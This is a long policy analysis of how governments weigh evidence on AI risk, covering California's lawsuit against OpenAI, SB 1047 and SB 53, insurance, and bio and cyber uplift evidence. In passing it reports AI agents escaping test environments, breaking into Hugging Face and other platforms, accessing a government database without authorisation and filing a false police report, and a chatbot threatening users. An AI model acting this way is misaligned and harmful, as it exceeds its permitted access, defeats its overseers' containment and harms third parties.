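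California's claims also differ from an ordinary negligence claim. The state alleges unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, so the case can cover more than the damage to one company. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that the complaint raises the possibility of agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks. A record of a break-in at a software company is weak evidence for those harms, so the state would need to show that the same containment failures could plausibly lead to them.

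OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This could help OpenAI show it was no more careless than its competitors. It could also help the state, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. US courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, since a whole industry can be careless.

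The court's orders may matter more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

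Four days earlier, advocacy groups had filed a broader suit against five developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want the court to halt further development. A halt would have the effect of a licensing decision, so it calls for the kind of evidence a licensing authority needs. Past incidents can show that companies lost control of some agents, but they cannot by themselves show that every more capable model would be too dangerous to build.

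### What each system leaves for later rules

A licensing authority can collect comparable results for every model it examines, including those that never cause harm. If it also follows the models after release, researchers can check whether high-scoring models cause more incidents. It learns less about the models it blocks, because nobody sees what they would have done. Other governments can benefit from the results only if they have access to them, and the federal framework and its benchmark are secret.

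Lawsuits produce fewer but much more detailed records. In US civil cases, each side can usually demand the other's internal documents and question witnesses under oath. A court could learn who saw a warning, what a safeguard would have cost and why the company decided against it. Other developers may learn from the court's decision what reasonable care requires. But lawsuits mostly concern cases where something went wrong, so they do not give a failure rate, and a settlement can keep the documents private.

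Pooling many cases can make such evidence more useful. In the United States, the Closed Claims Project combined records from medical malpractice cases to find recurring mistakes. Trout and colleagues credit the resulting best practices with helping to sharply reduce deaths. They propose a shared database of AI incidents that would include insurers' private records.

### Audits and insurance

Audits and insurance can bring some evidence from lawsuits into decisions made before release. Like a licensing authority, an auditor checks a developer or its customer against a standard before anything goes wrong, but an auditor usually cannot block a release. If the company is later sued, a favorable audit could help it show that it took reasonable care, while an unfavorable audit that it ignored would help the claimant.

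An insurer gives the company a financial reason to act on what the auditor finds. If tests suggest that a system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, the expected annual loss is $1 million. If a safeguard halves that chance, the insurer can reduce the premium by up to $500,000 before anyone sues. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores this way because AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past claims. The method works only if the scores predict real losses, and insurers would have to check those predictions against incidents.

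Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. AI insurance is much less developed. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that do not mention AI, so insurers are not charging for it. A company with such a policy gets no discount for being careful. Three developers also supply the models for more than 80 percent of business uses, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

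Anderljung and Weil both contributed to that report, although contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. It estimates that insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate. That would cover only a small fraction of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster, and an insurer whose policy stops at $5 billion has no reason to charge for losses above that amount. For catastrophes, the report suggests a fund owned jointly by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs, and government guarantees. A government that guaranteed the largest losses would have good reason to require safety measures in return, and it would need much the same evidence as a licensing authority to choose them.

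## How much evidence should a government wait for?

A government that has chosen between licensing and liability still has to decide when to act. Nearly everyone in this debate wants AI policy to rest on evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before imposing a costly rule and what it should do while it waits.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect statements, many of which they disagree with, from people who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk of AI. That year, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, writing that there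 was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. They would rather have governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents.

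Narayanan and Kapoor restate this view in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that limiting who can obtain powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. One defence against biological weapons is for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, which also hinders attackers who do not use AI. They want governments to invest in resilience now, and warn that those that fail to may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

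Their objection is also limited to safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as SB 1047, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some effects are also harder to study than others, and people can underestimate a danger that has not yet caused an accident. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

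Industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on smoking was in 1965.

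Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 others said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

A study of federal rulemaking complicates the comparison with tobacco. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. Businesses therefore do not seem to be overwhelming officials with technical material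 through public comments. But the study counted citations, so it could not detect research that companies funded or results that they kept private, which worry Casper and colleagues more.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of certain models, while process rules limit how developers work, such as by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

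They list 15 process goals, including outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. In February 2025, they judged that the United States fully met only one, having a government institute for AI safety, and that the European Union met nine.

One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies had already promised to do much of it. This answer is weaker for smaller companies, which had made no such promises. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to do.

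### Evidence other than observed harm

In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues take a third position, which concerns what should count as evidence. They accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and comparisons with past technologies, as well as observed harm. They do so partly because AI testing is immature. Regulators can demand randomised trials in medicine because it has a stronger scientific foundation.

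The energy industry is their main example of useful prediction. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. If independent experts had been able to check the company's research, governments could have acted on it decades earlier.

The history of the internet shows how delay can make safety problems harder to fix. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988, a student's program spread out of control, compromising 5 to 10 percent of all connected computers within a day and disabling or slowing many of them. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its basic weaknesses were very hard to remove. Unsafe designs can therefore become entrenched, just as supporters of waiting worry that bad rules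 will.

The history of tobacco supports both worries. Delay led to deaths, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on cigarette packets. Weak federal regulation then blocked stronger action by the states.

Conclusions drawn from historical comparisons depend on which cases are chosen. In tobacco, energy and internet security, early warnings proved right. A fair sample would also include technologies that people feared but turned out to be fairly safe. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often an early warning justifies a costly response.

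The three positions have similar aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce uncertainty, Casper and colleagues want rules that produce evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend transparency and incident reporting to produce evidence too. They mainly disagree about whether to adopt expensive rules before that evidence is available.

### Waiting as a calculation

Suppose that a government could adopt a rule today or adopt the same rule in a year. The choice affects only what happens during that year, unless an early mistake has lasting effects. Acting now is better if:

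expected harm prevented during the wait > cost of the rule during the wait + expected cost of designing it badly

The last term includes mistakes that continue after the wait because a legislature finds them hard to correct.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A government is considering a rule that would require filters and tighter security for models with advanced abilities in biology. The rule would cost $250 million a year, including the value of legitimate research it obstructs. Officials add $50 million a year for likely mistakes in its design, which makes $300 million. If the models give novices a lot of help, the rule would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. If they give little help, it would prevent $50 million. Officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the help is large, so the expected harm prevented each year is:

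0.2 × $1,000 million + 0.8 × $50 million = $240 million

The rule's expected benefit is $60 million less than its cost, so officials with no further evidence should not adopt it. The benefit and cost are equal when the chance of large uplift is about 26 percent, and officials should adopt the rule if the chance is higher than that.

Now suppose that a trial could settle the question in a year for $5 million, and that officials are planning over a five-year period. If they wait for the result, they have a 20 percent chance of adopting a rule that gains $700 million in each of the four remaining years, which is worth $560 million on average, or $555 million after paying for the trial. If they adopt the rule now, run the trial and repeal the rule if uplift is small, they lose $60 million on average in the first year and end with an average of $495 million.

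The table shows how the comparison changes if some mistakes are hard to reverse.

| Assumption | Adopt now and run the trial | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Either decision is easy to reverse | $495 million | $555 million |
| An unnecessary rule has a 50% chance of surviving the trial | $95 million | $555 million |
| If uplift is large, there is a 50% chance that a developer releases a dangerous model for download during the wait, making the rule useless | $495 million | $275 million |
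| Both | $95 million | $275 million |

In this example, an entrenched rule costs $400 million and an irreversible release costs $280 million, both much more than the $60 million lost in the first year. A legislature can reduce the risk of entrenchment with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless lawmakers renew it. If the clause worked perfectly and an irreversible release was this likely, adopting the rule now would be better than waiting.

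#### When a trial is worth buying

A trial has value only if a possible result would change the decision. Without a trial, the officials in the example would not adopt the rule. A perfect trial would lead them to adopt the rule when uplift is large, so the trial is worth up to $560 million to them.

Real trials make mistakes. Suppose that "large uplift" means a doubling of novices' success rate, and that the trial is about as big as the one in Cambridge. It would have a 39 percent chance of detecting the doubling and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A positive result would raise the officials' probability of large uplift from 20 to 66 percent, and they would adopt the rule. A negative result would lower it to 14 percent, and they would not. Over four years, a rule adopted correctly gains $2.8 billion and one adopted after a false alarm loses $1 billion. The trial is therefore worth:

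0.2 × 0.39 × $2,800 million − 0.8 × 0.05 × $1,000 million = $178 million

With 250 people in each group, the trial would have 80 percent power, be worth $408 million, and cost only a few million dollars more.

The same small trial can fail to change the decision of an official with a different starting estimate. An official who put the chance of large uplift at 2 percent would raise it only to 14 percent after a positive result, and would still reject the rule. One who started at 60 percent would lower it only to 49 percent after a negative result, and would still want the rule. When people call for more research before a rule, officials can usefully ask them which result would change their position.

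Lawmakers can also specify in law, before a result arrives, what the government will do in response. Governments already use if-then rules like this in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether dangerous uplift will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

The $1 billion of harm is the least certain number in the example, and a trial would not measure it. If the true figure were $300 million, the rule would merely break even if uplift was large, so no trial result could justify it. Expert estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by far more than this, as the survey by Parry and colleagues shows.

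The calculation supports Casper and colleagues' argument for cheap process rules. A reporting rule that cost $10 million a year and prevented no harm directly could still be worthwhile if the reports improved a later decision, as the larger trial did. But officials would need staff who could understand the reports and the power to act on them.

### California's changing standard

California's policy has shifted several times since 2024, and state officials have explained their reasons in public documents.

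#### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

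Newsom was asking for trend evidence and objecting to the use of computation as a measure of danger. He did not cite an uplift trial, although RAND and OpenAI had published theirs by then. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. In practice, he postponed a rule based on predicted problems after acting on documented ones.

Evidence may not have been the only consideration. The message also notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warns against restricting innovation. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis.

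Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help produce the missing analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their work became the California Report of June 2025.

#### SB 53 as a source of evidence

Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on companies' own tests to find that capabilities had improved quickly in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

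These results were mostly measurements of capability. Anthropic's own uplift trial had an indirect influence, because it contributed to the company's decision on Opus 4. The Cambridge trial could not have influenced the report, because it began days after the report came out.

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It took up the report's proposal to "trust but verify", letting companies design their own safety practices while giving others the means to check them. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's lawmakers, says the law's requirements focus largely on public reporting of models' capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework each year. The Legislature added assessments of catastrophic risk from models that companies use internally, protections for whistleblowers and civil penalties. In Casper and colleagues'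 terms, SB 53 is almost entirely a process law. It costs developers much less than a ban or a licence would, so weaker evidence could justify it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest account of how to put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law produces information for later policies without first settling which safeguards are best. The report says early choices will affect for years how California manages risks. Officials have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

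Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to do more than SB 53 does. They say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, sufficiently detailed company reports of serious incidents, and preparation for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces its successors. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on both this Carnegie report and the California Report, so the Carnegie report partly assesses an approach that its own writers helped design. It is more useful as a guide to implementation than as independent evidence that the approach works.

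In SB 53's first year, the break-in at Hugging Face caused no death or injury, so it did not fit the law's definition of loss of control. In September 2026, Newsom asked experts how to change the definition to include such attacks, which suggests that the law did not clearly cover them. A law meant to generate evidence can miss a major incident if its definitions are too narrow.

#### The recommendations of November 2026

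In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, which created a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which created a register of AI auditors. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to speed up both and to propose stronger rules within two months. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) gives recent incidents as the reason and names the attack on Hugging Face. He also told the agencies to consider a "kill switch" for shutting down models in an emergency, an idea from the bill he had vetoed.

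The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main proposals are:

- baseline safety standards that the state sets for all AI companies;
- independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- wider incident reporting, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown;
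- power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The governor's office said the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Incident data is therefore the most visible influence on this step. Without the number of tests run, the count of incidents does not show whether escapes became more common per test. But a few well-documented cases are enough to show that containment can fail.

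Incidents support some proposals better than others. They are direct evidence for wider reporting and for testing before release, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. They are weaker evidence for a shutdown power. OpenAI had an early warning and let the test continue, so a state official could have done better only with prompt information and better judgement. SB 53's usual 15-day reporting deadline would be too slow to provide that information. The case for the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement depends mostly on forecasts from capability trends, because the incidents involved agents breaking into computer systems, not AI designing its own successor.

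Public pressure is another explanation for the change. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes Newsom's change of position as a response to growing alarm. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed a call to slow development. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the polls cannot show how much the incidents changed opinion. The incidents probably influenced Newsom both as evidence about risk and by alarming voters, and nobody outside his office can easily separate the two effects.

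The two-year wait produced some useful information. The new proposals would cover all AI companies. This answers Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but it could burden companies whose systems pose little danger. Alondra Nelson, who argued for a high standard of evidence in the 2024 article she co-wrote, was one of four outside experts who advised on the new recommendations. Nobody can show that SB 1047 would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so it is uncertain whether the delay did more good than harm.

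California lawmakers may soon have to decide how much of this evidence is enough. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state's first summary of incident reports under SB 53 is due in 2027, so the legislature could vote on stricter rules before seeing the evidence that SB 53 was meant to produce.

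## What should a regulator conclude when the three kinds of evidence disagree?

Written tests, laboratory trials and incident records can disagree because they measure different steps between a model's abilities and actual harm. In 2025, AI models beat virologists on a written test but gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. In 2026, a new model showed a jump in hacking ability months before officials saw a rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the attackers seem to have relied on cheaper tools. In both cases, Anthropic had to choose its safeguards before the later evidence existed.

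### Biology in 2025

The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what has gone wrong in difficult experiments. It uses questions that people could not answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. A model could therefore beat most experts while getting more than half the answers wrong. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of the experts in early 2025.

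When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, its policy required stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It also required them if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below that level.

Anthropic's own planning trial was inconclusive. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, plans by the control group scored 25 percent on average and plans by people with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8 and judged the result "sufficiently close". Each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so at the extremes the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), on either side of the limit.

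In May 2025, Anthropic turned on the safeguards for Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if later evidence allowed. The safeguards included filters for a narrow class of dangerous questions and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. The company expected the filters to block some legitimate questions and add moderately to its computing costs.

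The Cambridge trial, which began the next month and included Opus 4 without its filters, found no significant uplift. Anthropic could not have known this in May, so the result is not a reason to call the safeguards a mistake. Ho and Berg judged the decision before the trial started, after reviewing eight developers' biological tests. They did not find strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still considered Anthropic "largely justified" because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

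That judgement holds up well because the company could easily remove the filters later but could not undo an attack. The trial result would not have settled the matter either, since it did not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

The test and the trial also did not contradict each other, because the test measured how well a model answered precise questions and the trial measured what novices managed to do with its answers. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a novice often cannot do.

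A better criticism is that a company can almost never rule out a risk, so this standard could keep a safeguard in place forever. Holden Karnofsky, who led a later revision of Anthropic's policy, gives this view some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that more than nine months after the decision, and despite a well-funded trial, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He was also unsure whether making the filters hard to evade had been worth the effort. By then, however, the question concerned newer models, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found that these models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held novices back.

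### Claude Mythos Preview and the attacks of autumn 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Willison quotes the company as saying it did not plan a general release and first needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs.

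The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

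Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The disagreement arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models got nearly everything right on some older tests.

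The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so organisations were also searching harder. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain from Mythos Preview probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

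Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, disputes that the model broke the trend, after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. He still thinks its hacking ability is dangerous enough to justify restricting the model. For that decision, the level of ability matters more than whether it arrived ahead of the trend.

#### Predicted, or merely first?

The rise in AI-assisted attacks from September does little to confirm the warnings in April. A rise in attacks supports a prediction only if it would have been less likely had the prediction been wrong. SecurityWeek reported in April that such capabilities would soon spread, but gave no date or quantity, so almost any later increase in attacks would fit the prediction.

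How the attacks worked is more informative. Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to exploit flaws, including previously unknown ones. The autumn attacks exploited only known flaws. Martin reports that the NCSC attributed their lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

Timing is less decisive. If the trend had continued, an ordinary leading model would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026, though Epoch AI's full interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. Open models lag behind the leaders, so the ones attackers had in September were probably weaker than Mythos Preview, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

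An older NCSC forecast did better. In May 2025, the agency predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes. It observed this mechanism 18 months later. The prediction was still fairly safe, because the agency did not estimate the size of the increase.

So the gradual improvement and spread of AI tools predicted the attacks, while the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities mostly only preceded them. The April restriction may have prevented other attacks, but the autumn figures cannot show that, nor do they show that the fear of new flaws was unfounded. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the testers had planted no flaw.

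The NCSC later dated the rise in attacks to September, but nobody had observed it yet, so an official who looked for confirmation that month would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Martin reported at the time that an NCSC official expected attacks to grow because defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers.

### Weighing evidence with likelihood ratios

Officials can combine conflicting results by asking how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The answer is called the likelihood ratio:

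likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false

updated odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Take the claim that AI doubled novices' success at the core tasks in the Cambridge trial, and compare it with the claim that AI made no difference. With 39 percent power, the trial had a 61 percent chance of missing a doubling. If AI made no difference, the chance of a non-significant result was about 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.61 ÷ 0.95, or 0.64. Someone who began with even odds, 50 to 50, should move only to about 39 to 61. (The match with the 39 percent power is a coincidence.)

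The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the effect and with how much of the result an official uses.

| Result | Effect considered | Probability with the effect | Probability with no effect | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Success rate doubles | 61% | 95% | 0.64 | 39 to 61 |
| No significant difference | Success rate rises to 27%, as forecast | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 5 to 95 |
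| Four of the nine successes were in the AI group | Success rate doubles | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29 to 71 |

The last row uses the actual count. If AI made no difference, each of the nine people who finished was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the success rate, about six of the nine should have come from the AI group. Only four did. This is stronger evidence against a doubling than "not significant" suggests, though a doubling is still quite possible.

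An official also needs a likelihood ratio for the written test, and has to estimate it by judgement. Suppose 90 percent of models able to double novices' success would beat the experts on the test, and 45 percent of models without this ability would too. Beating the experts then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 45, or 2, while failing to beat them has a ratio of 10 ÷ 55, or 0.18. This fits Ho and Berg's view that a low score is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret.

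Multiplying the test's ratio by the trial's gives 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. An official who started at even odds would end at about 44 to 56, slightly more doubtful than before. On these assumptions, neither hearing that AI beats the experts nor hearing that the trial found nothing should have changed anyone's mind much.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. The first and third rows of the table describe the same participants, so an official should use only one of them.

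The mistake is harder to notice with benchmarks. Suppose a model beats experts on five biology tests, each with a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 32, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 97 percent. But Luca Righetti of METR notes that many benchmark scores seem highly correlated, even across different subjects, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. The ratio for the second test should therefore compare how likely a good score is, given the first result, when the claim is true and when it is false. If those probabilities are 95 percent and 90 percent, the second test has a ratio of only 1.06. If the other three also have a ratio of 1.06, the five tests together raise the probability to about 71 percent.

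The cyber case has the same problem. Epoch AI included AISI's tests in its index, so AISI's findings and the seven-month estimate are not two independent reasons for concern.

Incident data can also include predictions. In May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of software fixes (*Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, 2026). The OECD's incident monitor then created an entry for this kind of warning, titled *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026), and cited models like Mythos as the reason. An official who added the monitor's count to the test results would count the models' abilities twice, once as a trend and once as an incident.

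As a precaution, a regulator can group sources by origin before assigning any ratios. Results that share a model, a set of tests or the same news reports go in one group, and each group gets a single ratio.

### Using one kind of evidence to check another

Few regulators will want to calculate ratios for every decision, and many of the inputs would be guesses. Regulators can get much of the benefit by using each kind of evidence to decide what to look for in the others.

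Trends can show when a trial is worth running. While models scored below experts on biology tests, developers could reasonably use those scores to help rule out a serious danger. Once models outscored the experts, the scores could no longer do this, and trials were needed to measure what novices could do with a model's help. Because trials take a long time to prepare, a regulator should start planning one when scores approach the expert level.

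A trial can in turn show how much practical help a given score represents. In the Cambridge trial, models with mid-2025 scores gave novices a modest gain at most, unless the pooled estimate was badly wrong. Scores have risen since. *RSP Evaluations*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card, gives virology test scores of 48.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4 percent for Mythos Preview. It would take a second trial to find out whether those nine points matter in a laboratory. With results at two different scores, a regulator could begin to estimate how much uplift comes with a given improvement, although two results cannot show whether the relationship is linear.

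Incidents are most useful for testing the threat model. The autumn attacks involved known flaws and cheap models. In the summer, models that reached real systems during developers' own security tests had also mostly used basic methods, such as exposed passwords. If officials had assumed in April that the main danger came from the most capable model finding unknown flaws, they would have concentrated on restricting who could use that model, which would have done little against most of the autumn attacks. The incidents favour rules that get organisations to fix known flaws quickly and that make stolen or resold access harder to use.

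### Fixing triggers in advance

Regulators who can weigh the evidence however they like can justify a wide range of conclusions. Suppose an official who supports a rule gives the virology test a ratio of 3 and treats the trial simply as non-significant, which gives it a ratio of 0.64. The combined ratio is 1.9, which raises the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 66 percent. An opponent who gives the test a ratio of 1.2 and uses the trial's actual count of successes gets a combined ratio of 0.48, which lowers the probability to about 32 percent. Both officials can defend their numbers, and both can choose them after seeing which conclusion they lead to.

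Righetti recommends that companies decide beforehand which results should lead to safeguards. A regulator could similarly publish its planned responses before a trial starts. The following rules are an invented example for models that run on a developer's own computers. They use the 95 percent interval for the risk ratio.

| Result | Response set in advance |
|---|---|
| A leading model beats the average expert on a virology test | Developers must filter dangerous questions, and a laboratory trial begins |
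| The trial rules out an effect as large as a doubling | Developers may relax the filters |
| The interval includes both no effect and a doubling | The filters stay, and researchers run a larger trial |
| The whole interval is above 1, and it reaches 2 or more | Developers must also strengthen security |

The interval in the Cambridge trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the third row would have applied. Neither side could have claimed the result settled the matter. A sunset clause could prevent an inconclusive result from keeping the filters in place forever.

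#### What happened to Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic has used triggers of this kind since 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar policies. Anthropic's experience shows several ways such triggers can fail.

A threshold can be badly chosen. Ho and Berg noticed that the planning trial for Opus 4 also had a higher limit of five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 percent, so a model would have needed 125 percent to reach that limit, which is impossible if 100 percent was the highest possible score. The result was 2.53 times the control group's score, just below the lower limit of 2.8, and the company had to use its judgement anyway. It chose caution, but another company could have cited the lower limit and released the model without the safeguards.

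A company can also change a trigger before it takes effect. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached the level below, ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the company for releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

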